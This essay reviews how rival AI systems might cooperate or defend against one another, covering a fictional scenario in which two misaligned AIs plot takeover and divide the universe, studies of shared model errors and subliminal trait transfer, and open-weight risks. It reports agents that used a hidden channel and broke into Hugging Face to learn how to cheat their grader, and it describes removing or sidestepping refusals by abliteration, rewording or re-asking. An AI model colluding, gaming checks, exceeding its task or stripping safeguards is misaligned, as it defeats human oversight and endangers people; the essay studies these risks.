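A better offer could make informing the better choice for each AI, whatever the other did. If people promised 40 and the AIs were 90% sure of getting it, informing on a partner that had joined would be worth 36. Better defences could have the same effect. If the plot had only a 10% chance of success, joining would be worth 5 at most, and even the original offer would be enough. Buterin's filters and secure software could therefore help to break up an alliance between AIs as well as defeat an attack.

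The AIs' goals also matter. Suppose 1% of all resources would satisfy an AI as fully as half of them would. It would then care only whether the plot was more likely to succeed than people were to keep their promise, and it would prefer a small, certain promise over a large, doubtful one. But if A and B had exactly the same goals, A would value B's share as much as its own. The plot would then be worth 60 to each of them, and neither would have any reason to fear a double-cross.

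More AIs make a secret harder to keep, provided they decide independently. If there are ten of them and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is only 35%. But if they are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is still 90%.

### The bargain over space

In the three-lab scenario from AI Futures Project, Agent-4 and Deep-1 must decide whether to cooperate when Chinese hackers bring a copy of Agent-4 to DeepCent. Each wants to cooperate for now and seize power alone later. They deal with this through something like a corporate merger, mixing hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs throughout DeepCent's research so that neither can do without the other. Kokotajlo wrote that he hadn't thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs might cooperate in that situation until he read the scenario.

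By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 (formerly Deep-1) control weapons in several countries. An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America keeps improving its AI. Elara-3, the aligned American AI, advises the government to make a deal, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as people do. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two misaligned AIs conclude that they probably can't provoke a big enough war and contact Elara-3 directly.

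Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for America and its allies. Deep-2's share is twice Agent-4's because it has more computing power and the Chinese government trusts it.

This settlement is very generous to two AIs that gave themselves a 10% chance of taking over. Judged only by the odds of winning, they could expect about 10% of space from a fight, but the settlement gives them 75%. The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small, certain share to the risk of losing everything. The bargain makes sense only if people care much more about avoiding that war than about getting most of space.

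The scenario fits parts of both sides' arguments. People do give up a large share of future resources, which Finnveden thought unlikely, but they do it under threat. As Davidson suggested, only a few people have to agree. Outside the AIs, only the highest levels of the American government know about the division of space. Neither misaligned AI informs on the other, even though their odds are poor. But nobody offers either of them a reward for informing, and each expects to be powerless against America without the other.

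The three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. For the first few months, countries shut down about 90% of their AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that inspectors can see that nobody is training a stronger AI. After that, tamper-resistant devices on the servers let auditors check this, and the datacentres gradually come back into use. Even the AIs aren't entirely sure that Consensus-1 will honour their agreement, because alignment is difficult for them too.

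Ruthenis's worry also comes true for some of the people. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their host governments about the public treaty but not about the division of space, and those governments can't examine Consensus-1 well enough to find out. America later helps to overthrow several of those governments. The Americans do better because Elara-3 negotiates for them and tells them everything. So in this story people can make a deal with misaligned AIs only because they already have a trustworthy AI. The scenario's author thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he let it hold largely because that was easier to model.

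### How alike today's models are

Nobody can yet test how rival superintelligences would treat each other. But researchers have measured whether today's models make the same mistakes, which gives some idea of how independent those models are.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, so random mistakes would match a third of the time. Their mistakes matched 60% of the time. In another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, mistakes matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

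Models from the same company were more alike. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, design and size. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

They also simulated job applications in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some agreement between the models is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly with every employer. Still, if one AI overlooks a flaw in a country's defences, another may well overlook it too.

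Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure they started from is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both should be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they should match on 82%. If they match on 91% instead, the formula gives 0.5, where 0 means they are no more alike than chance and 1 means they always match. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

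Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models graded the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and they gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and one of Meta's Llama models 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

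These models are old now, but a newer test gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the difficulty was finding out which one. Officials with several disagreeing AIs would have the same problem.

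Two AIs can make the same mistake without sharing a goal, just as two people can miss the same exam question without conspiring, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. These results are a reason not to rely on one company's AI to catch another's errors, but they are weak evidence about whether the two AIs would plot together.

### Traits that pass between models

Models can pick up preferences from one another as well as mistakes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The experimenters told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer containing anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then often named the cat as its favourite animal, though the word never appeared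 in the lists it was trained on.

It seems to matter a lot that the student and teacher started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues argued that when two models begin with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to make it more like the other in general. If so, a model that another company built from scratch should be fairly safe from this effect.

Later experiments mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between a Qwen model and one of Ai2's OLMo models, in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different starting weights and designs. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than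 any student in a comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

The effect also depends on how the student learns. Nief and colleagues called it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on about 26,000 number lists, a student named the cat as its favorite 87% of the time with the smallest add-on but only 3% of the time with full training. Full training also passed on the preference when they used far more data. A large company that trains its next model on the previous one's output might have that much data.

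A plan to seize power is much more complicated to pass on than a harmless love of cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a model could pass on something harder than a preference. It taught a teacher model an arbitrary mathematical function, then trained a student model on the teacher's ordinary text. The student learned a little of the function. Its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the results, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple straight-line formula. The effect was substantial only when the student could see the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which companies rarely show to competitors.

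Hidden preferences may pass between different companies' models more through ordinary writing than through lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered everyday questions. The experimenters removed every answer that seemed to show the preference, but student models from other families still picked it up, probably because the remaining answers contained faint traces of it. Companies that train on a competitor's answers do something similar on a much larger scale. AIs from different companies are therefore probably more independent than successive models from one company, but less independent than one might assume from their separate names.

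### The Hugging Face break-in

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents acted together against their developer's wishes. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its hacking test separate from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

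Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they wanted to cheat the program that marked their work. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and weren't trying to take over anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they generally tended to help their "peers".

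About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, but not all 1,200 were running at the same time. Of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. One agent organised much of the earlier work and handed out tasks to hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, just to get information for the rest. But the agents sometimes got in each other's way or came into conflict.

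This gives some support to Finnveden's argument. The agents found a channel that their developer hadn't intended, and they cooperated without contracts or any way to punish cheating. Their behaviour also shows that an AI can go along with a group even when it recognises that the group is doing wrong.

But these agents came from one company, and most of them were copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal OpenAI model. The agents also had much the same task and goals, so they were more like the pair with identical goals in the example above than like two rivals who would have to divide the world between them. An agent from Anthropic or Google might have joined just as readily, or it might not have been inclined to treat OpenAI's agents as peers.

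*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions one agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Davidson's argument needs an agent to also tell people what the others are doing, and nobody offered these agents a reward for that. A more informative test would put agents from several companies in the same situation and promise them a reward for reporting the others.

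## How much weaker a defending AI can be

Even a trustworthy rival that refuses to join the other AIs would probably be some months behind the leader. It would have to protect people from an attacker that is better at designing viruses, finding flaws in software and winning arguments. Whether it could do this depends on what counts as success, and on how much easier defending is than attacking.

### Surviving a strike and winning a war

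In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin sets a low bar for the defender, which only has to make partial failure likely enough to deter the leader from attacking. Kokotajlo sets a much higher bar, since France would still have to win a war against the leader's robots and drones.

Air filters and secure software might be enough for Buterin, but in a war France would also need factories and weapons. The attacker might not need to be superintelligent. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more capable than people could win if they coordinated, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

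Lukas Finnveden's idea of giving different military units AIs from different companies would make the leader's army less dangerous. Kokotajlo agreed that America could do this but didn't expect it to, because it would slow the country down in its race with China, officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's AIs were safe, and those AIs would be superhumanly good at lobbying.

Buterin's bar partly depends on Kokotajlo's. A failed strike would start a war, so the leader has less to fear from failure if it expects to win that war. Suppose the leader values success at 100, peace at 80 and defeat at 0. If a failed strike means defeat, the leader gains by striking only when its chance of success is above 80%. But if it would still win the war 70% of the time, a failed strike is worth 70, and the chance of success only has to be above a third. A long war would also destroy things the leader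 wants, which makes failure less attractive. Still, the threat of partial failure won't deter the leader much unless people have some prospect of holding out after the strike.

### When a tenth of the capability is enough

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence, the balance is 3:1.

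At a balance of k:1, a defender can hold out if it has more than 1/k of the capability the attacker uses against it. This table shows how much capability a defender needs when the leader's total is 100.

| Balance | Leader attacks with everything | Leader attacks with a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 100 | 20 |
| 3:1 | 33 | 7 |
| 10:1 | 10 | 2 |
| 20:1 | 5 | 1 |

If an attacker needs three times the defender's capability to win, a defender with a tenth of the leader's capability loses to an all-out attack but holds out if the leader can spare only a fifth of its capability. If the attacker needs 20 times as much, the same defender has twice what it needs even against an all-out attack.

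However, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that extra spending by both sides often helps attackers at first, while the defence still has gaps, and helps defenders later, once they can cover everything. They give the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because the attacker goes round it, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value. France's fortified Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in the Second World War.

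Their model of an invasion shows how a very weak defender can hold. Suppose that a front has ten points, that each side can fit only one unit of troops at each point, and that an attacker must outnumber the defenders at a point by more than two to one to break through. A defender with five units can put half a unit at every point. Even an attacker with fifty units can't break through, because it can't fit more than one unit at any point. But if the defender has only four units, spread the same way, the attacker can break through at all ten.

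More spending doesn't always help the defender. Interceptor missiles sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a wall of them because they would get in each other's way. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many of the attacker's get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might eventually fill the air around a target well enough to protect it, but they are far from certain. They leave diseases to future work.

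### Filters against an engineered virus

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If measures push the number below 1, the outbreak dies out. Buterin guesses that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by 3, and a stronger immune response in the airways by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of

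4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

The usual estimates of R0 for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, are 12 to 18. Buterin's measures would reduce this to between 0.67 and 1, enough to stop the disease, but only barely at the top of the range. He thinks much larger reductions are possible.

A filter also works on a virus that nobody has seen before, so the AI that installs it doesn't have to be as good at biology as the AI that designed the virus. Finding a cure is harder. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker one. A defender less capable than the attacker therefore shouldn't rely on finding a cure.

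The factor of 18 assumes that the measures cover everyone. For a disease with an R0 of 15, full coverage brings R0 down to 0.83, but if a fifth of transmission happens in places with none of these measures, R0 falls only to about 3.7 and the disease still spreads fast. In the thread under Kokotajlo's post, the commenter Viliam guessed that fewer than 1% of people would be prepared. He also suggested that the AI could make preparation look foolish, keep a list of the people who prepared anyway, and sell filters that stop every virus except its own.

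Quarantine requires people to know they are infected, but the weapons in *AI 2027* spread without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin proposes continuously sequencing genetic material in the environment, which would detect new viruses, including ones that are dangerous only in combination. Ordinary PCR tests find only sequences that someone already knows to look for.

The attacker can also infect many people directly. If each case leads to 0.83 new ones on average, each person infected in the initial release leads to about six cases, including their own. Ten million initial infections would lead to about sixty million cases. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but most of humanity would survive, so it would count as a partial failure in Buterin's sense.

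Others are less hopeful about biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage, and says AI may increase it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, rates biology as strongly favouring offence, though it calls its ratings speculative. Both describe the balance today, whereas Buterin imagines buildings that AI has refitted by 2030. He admits that his argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). He expects both to kill too slowly for a sudden, complete victory, and thinks it is easier to see how people could defend against them.

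### Software with no flaws left to find

Buterin is most confident about software. If developers have AI that finds bugs or proves their absence, they can fix every bug before release. He expects two kinds of flaw to remain: misunderstandings about what people wanted the program to do, and bugs in programs where security doesn't matter much. He doesn't expect either to let an attacker take over the systems that keep people alive.

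Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws supports part of this. A program has N flaws, and each side finds them at random, one for each unit of effort. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the expected number of these is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

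| Attacker's effort | Exploitable flaws if the defender makes an equal effort | Exploitable flaws if the defender makes a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 500 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker defender also becomes safe, but only once both sides are ten times as strong as they need to be for a defender equal to the attacker to be safe. When an equal defender has found every flaw, the weaker one still has 90 exploitable flaws.

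The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, so in practice the defender has to find them faster than programmers create them. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if their AIs resemble each other. But a weaker AI might be unable to find some flaws however long it ran, and a single one in the wrong place could be enough for an attacker. A mathematical proof would protect against such flaws better than a search, because it can rule out a whole class of them, including ones the defender would never have found.

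Buterin also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies working at 2,400 times human speed can't write secure code, superintelligence must be much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. That is a good reason to think secure code is possible, but it doesn't show that a weaker AI could write it in time, because in the race ending those copies work for the misaligned side.

He concedes that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder will find lots of bugs in the short term. The danger lasts longer for organisations that are slow to act. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that even a balance that favours defenders doesn't help a company that spends nothing on defence. A hospital that runs old software can remain vulnerable for years after an AI has found the flaw and written the fix. An AI that planned to attack would have good reason to do so in that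 period.

### A weaker adviser against a better persuader

Buterin thinks a loyal AI on people's own devices could protect them from manipulation even if it were slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. An early example of this kind of defense is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone.

AI can already out-argue experts in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight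 hours and competed for cash prizes. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text in less time. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A rule limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies could therefore protect people from models like these without a second AI. Such a rule might not work against an AI that chose its words much better, or one that advised a minister every day for a year.

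*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to Buterin's adviser. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with advice from a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden goal. The manipulative chatbot succeeded 65.4% of the time when users had no warnings, and 30.4% of the time when a weaker model read the conversation and privately warned them. The warnings also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest chatbots, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In simulations where another AI was the target, even advisers much less capable than the manipulator cut its success rate by 21.2 points on average.

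This is encouraging because it suggests that noticing manipulation takes less ability than manipulating. But the two models in the human experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, were much closer in ability than a superintelligence and a follower might be. A 30% success rate is also high for an AI that can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one in five would succeed more than 80% of the time.

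Simpler protections help less. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 1.8 points. People also don't always resist a trick they know about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studied an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics. Participants challenged the AI's advice roughly six times as often as they challenged its intentions.

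Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build such defences in time. In the thread under Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had built an AI in advance that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. He added that even Covid-19 hadn't led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defence.

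His question is a problem for Buterin even if the technology works. Wachowiak and colleagues needed only an ordinary, commercially available model for their adviser, yet in 2026 they still described proposals for countermeasures as rare. Buterin could reply that scams give people a stronger reason to pay for protection, and that a few thousand officials may matter more than the whole public. But the timing is worse against a superintelligent persuader, because Kokotajlo expects that nobody will be able to build a good enough adviser until 2028, by which time OpenBrain already has superintelligence.

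### Truth and support against freedom to do harm

Two equally capable AIs can have very different chances if only one is aligned. In its commentary on the three-lab scenario, AI Futures Project gives aligned AIs two advantages. They can tell the truth about themselves, whereas a false story eventually conflicts with the facts. And if people work out which AIs are aligned, they can give those AIs more chips and other help, which is how Elara-3 eventually overtakes both misaligned AIs.

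Misaligned AIs have advantages too. They are free to cause harm, so they can concentrate on whichever field most favours attackers. They also don't have to ask permission. Elara-3 would have rejected a plan like Agent-4's secret help for criminals, or asked its company first.

The law holds back a defending AI in other ways. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains, a private security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' own computers. A police AI has to wait for a crime and can't act across the border, and a military AI that acts abroad might start a war. But a lawful defender can openly hire people, work with the authorities and win public trust. Byrnes (2022), however, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists people's lack of trust in good AIs as one reason those AIs would often fail to stop bad ones.

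The scenario's author thinks Agent-4 and its ally would eventually have taken over if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them. So Elara-3's side had to hold out for only a few months. A defender that never catches up has to hold out indefinitely, which is much harder. If its defences have a 99% chance of holding each month, they have an 89% chance of lasting a year but only a 9% chance of lasting twenty years.

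### An attack nobody listed

Abram Demski objected that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need any of the weapons Buterin discusses, because it would probably find a better method than any people can think of. Viliam added that it could use several weapons at once, poisoning the water and turning household machines against their owners while the virus spread.

The attacker may need to win in only one field to take over, in which case it can ignore the defences in all the others. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the single domain theorem. If the defences in five fields each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. A sixth field that nobody had thought of would have no defences.

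If Demski is right, countermeasures to known attacks aren't enough. It makes more sense to invest in protection that doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance, such as isolated computers, local stores of food and medicine, and self-sufficient communities. Buterin calls this armouring the sheep rather than hunting the wolves, and he prefers it partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack. Kokotajlo also wants to armour the sheep where possible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour, and he thinks superintelligence is similar.

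The objection also challenges Kokotajlo's view that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs. In a field that strongly favours attackers, a weaker AI might find an attack that the leader had missed. Byrnes goes further and thinks only extreme measures may work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such AIs, or relying on friendly AIs that people can't correct.

The leading AI could simulate a new kind of attack but couldn't test it on the world's population first, and some doubt about the result might be enough to deter an AI with a lot to lose. How much doubt remained would depend on how far ahead it was. Another commenter, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that arguments about particular weapons are really arguments about how much smarter than humans the AI will be. An AI slightly ahead of the defender's might find an attack that the defender had overlooked but could understand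 and counter once it began, while one far ahead might find an attack that the defender couldn't understand even as it happened.

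## Open weights in the hands of attackers and defenders

A model that can help a country defend itself against the leading AI may also be able to help a criminal attack a hospital. This is a problem for anyone who wants capability to spread, and open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can take them back once they are released.

### Relative and absolute capability

Protection against a dominant AI depends on how close other AIs are to the leader in capability, while misuse depends on what people can do with the best model they can get. A terrorist can use a downloaded model much weaker than OpenBrain's, as long as it is good enough for one particular attack.

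Suppose the leader's capability is 160 on some scale, its closest rival's is 150 and the best open-weight model's is 145. Suppose also that amateurs can carry out a certain attack once they have a model at 150. The rival then builds a model at 155 and can either publish its weights or keep the model closed.

| | Leader | Closest rival | Best open model | Gap to the rival | Gap to the open model | Can amateurs attack? |
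|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 160 | 150 | 145 | 10 | 15 | No |
| The rival publishes its new model | 160 | 155 | 155 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| The rival keeps its new model closed | 160 | 155 | 145 | 5 | 15 | No |
| The rival published, then only the leader improved | 170 | 155 | 155 | 15 | 15 | Yes |

Publishing the model shrinks the public's disadvantage from 15 points to 5, but it also lets amateurs carry out the attack. In the last row, the public is as far behind the leader as it was at the start, and amateurs can still attack. The benefit of a release therefore fades as the leader improves, unless somebody keeps publishing better models. The harm lasts until defences improve. If hospitals fix their software so that the attack requires a model at 160, amateurs can no longer use the published model to carry it out.

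The third row shows that several closed companies can compete closely without giving amateurs anything. This was roughly the situation in August 2026, when OpenAI was less than two months behind Anthropic and the best open model was about five months behind. Buterin's first condition, that at least one follower stays close, therefore doesn't require open weights.

But few companies offer closed models, and a government can merge them or order them to stop serving a customer. These companies also decide what customers may use their models for. A small country that guarded its networks with a closed model would need the company's permission for as long as it used the model.

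### Buterin and Kokotajlo on open models

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin considers the "open source bad" attitude increasingly risky. People who oppose open weights often reason that defence is hopeless, so a well-meaning developer with an aligned AI has to reach superintelligence before anyone worse gets dangerous capabilities. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up, and holding everyone else back would help create that situation.

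Buterin adds that speeding up the most advanced AI isn't good just because it is done openly. An open developer that overtook the leader would leave nobody behind, but it would also bring superintelligence closer and leave less time to prepare. His argument supports followers that publish their models much more strongly than it supports an open project that tries to win the race.

He also regards actors close to the military as the main source of risk, and he fears they will get themselves exempted from any treaty on advanced hardware. On this view, a rule that kept strong models from the public but not from armies would leave the worst danger in place and weaken the people who have to defend against it.

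Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models carries risks. He and Buterin disagree more about how to protect people once dangerous capabilities exist. Buterin would rather strengthen the defences of potential victims than pursue potential attackers, while Kokotajlo doubts that such defences alone would be enough against superintelligence.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

This disagreement goes back to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

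Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, somebody would. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns or solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few will want to cause destruction.

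Some made-up numbers show why open models matter so much on this view. If one person in ten million wants to kill as many people as possible, there are about 800 of them in the world. Suppose a published model gives each a 1% chance of succeeding. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^800 = 99.97%.

If better defences make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed, the figure falls to about 8%. If the police instead catch 90% of the attackers beforehand, it falls only to 55%. Together, the two measures bring it below 1%. In this example better defences help more than police work, but they have to be extremely good, and the police work is still worthwhile.

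Deterrence is also weaker here than in Buterin's main argument, because some of the 800 people may have nothing they fear losing, and others may expect nobody to identify them.

Bostrom considers several ways out, including restricting dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, and much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He discusses universal surveillance in some detail, including its dangers. Buterin complains that people who discuss the hypothesis often assume that a hegemon with universal surveillance is the only solution. He argues that this can't work in a world without a hegemon, and that a state that tries to protect itself by controlling others may frighten them into arming. He would rather do the hard work of making the world less vulnerable.

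### Resilience or non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from very different assumptions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish non-proliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, from resilience, which prepares society to cope with AI no matter who has it. In the table's terms, non-proliferation keeps the best open model below the level at which an attack becomes possible, and resilience raises that level.

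They argue that non-proliferation would be hard to enforce. The knowledge to train a model is widespread and training is getting cheaper, so controls would have to cover more and more people in every country. Limiting AI to a few developers would also create single points of failure. If everyone relied on the same two or three models, one flaw could affect everyone, and the models' developers would gain a great deal of power.

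They also doubt that a model is the right place to stop misuse. When a model is asked to write a polite email to an employee, the request usually doesn't show whether the email is part of a fraud. The company's email filter and payment procedures can use more information, and they work just as well if a person wrote the message.

This argument is convincing for fraud and much of computer crime, where defenders can survive many small failures and learn from them, but less convincing for an engineered pandemic, where one failure might be a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, whereas Buterin grants the pace of *AI 2027*. If the next dangerous ability arrives in months, society may not have time to become resilient to it, although any controls would also last less time at that pace.

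### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading closed models. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

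Hugging Face then analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It reconstructed what the attackers had done, listed the passwords and keys they had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the keys left the company. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, in which GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the code the agents had encrypted.

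The case supports Buterin's claim that a defender can use a weaker AI against a stronger one. The attackers were some of OpenAI's newest models, while GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. But GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct a break-in that had already gone on for more than four days, and reading a log is probably much easier than keeping the attacker out.

Closed companies could fix part of the problem by recognising trustworthy defenders and letting them do such work. The companies would need to check a customer's identity quickly during an emergency, and the customer would still have to send its secrets to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident happens. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

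Open models are also useful for more routine defence. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets one user reach another user's data. Semgrep scored each model by combining the share of real flaws it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%, but each real flaw cost $0.15 to find with GLM-5.3 and $1.04 with Opus. The scores vary a lot between runs, and the older GLM-5.2 did slightly better than both. Still, a hospital or small company with little money could search about seven times as much code for the same money with the open model.

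### What happens to the safeguards

Companies that keep their model weights private use several layers of safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs, and watch for suspicious customers and ban them. When someone finds a way around these safeguards, the company can update them for all users.

Like a stolen model, a downloaded one keeps only one safeguard, its training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. One way is "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 and that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

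Attackers may not need to change a model's weights to misuse it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. Known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack and stated no malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it changed only the wording of its requests, not the weights.

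AISI had even less trouble. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and asking again a few times was enough to change its answer.

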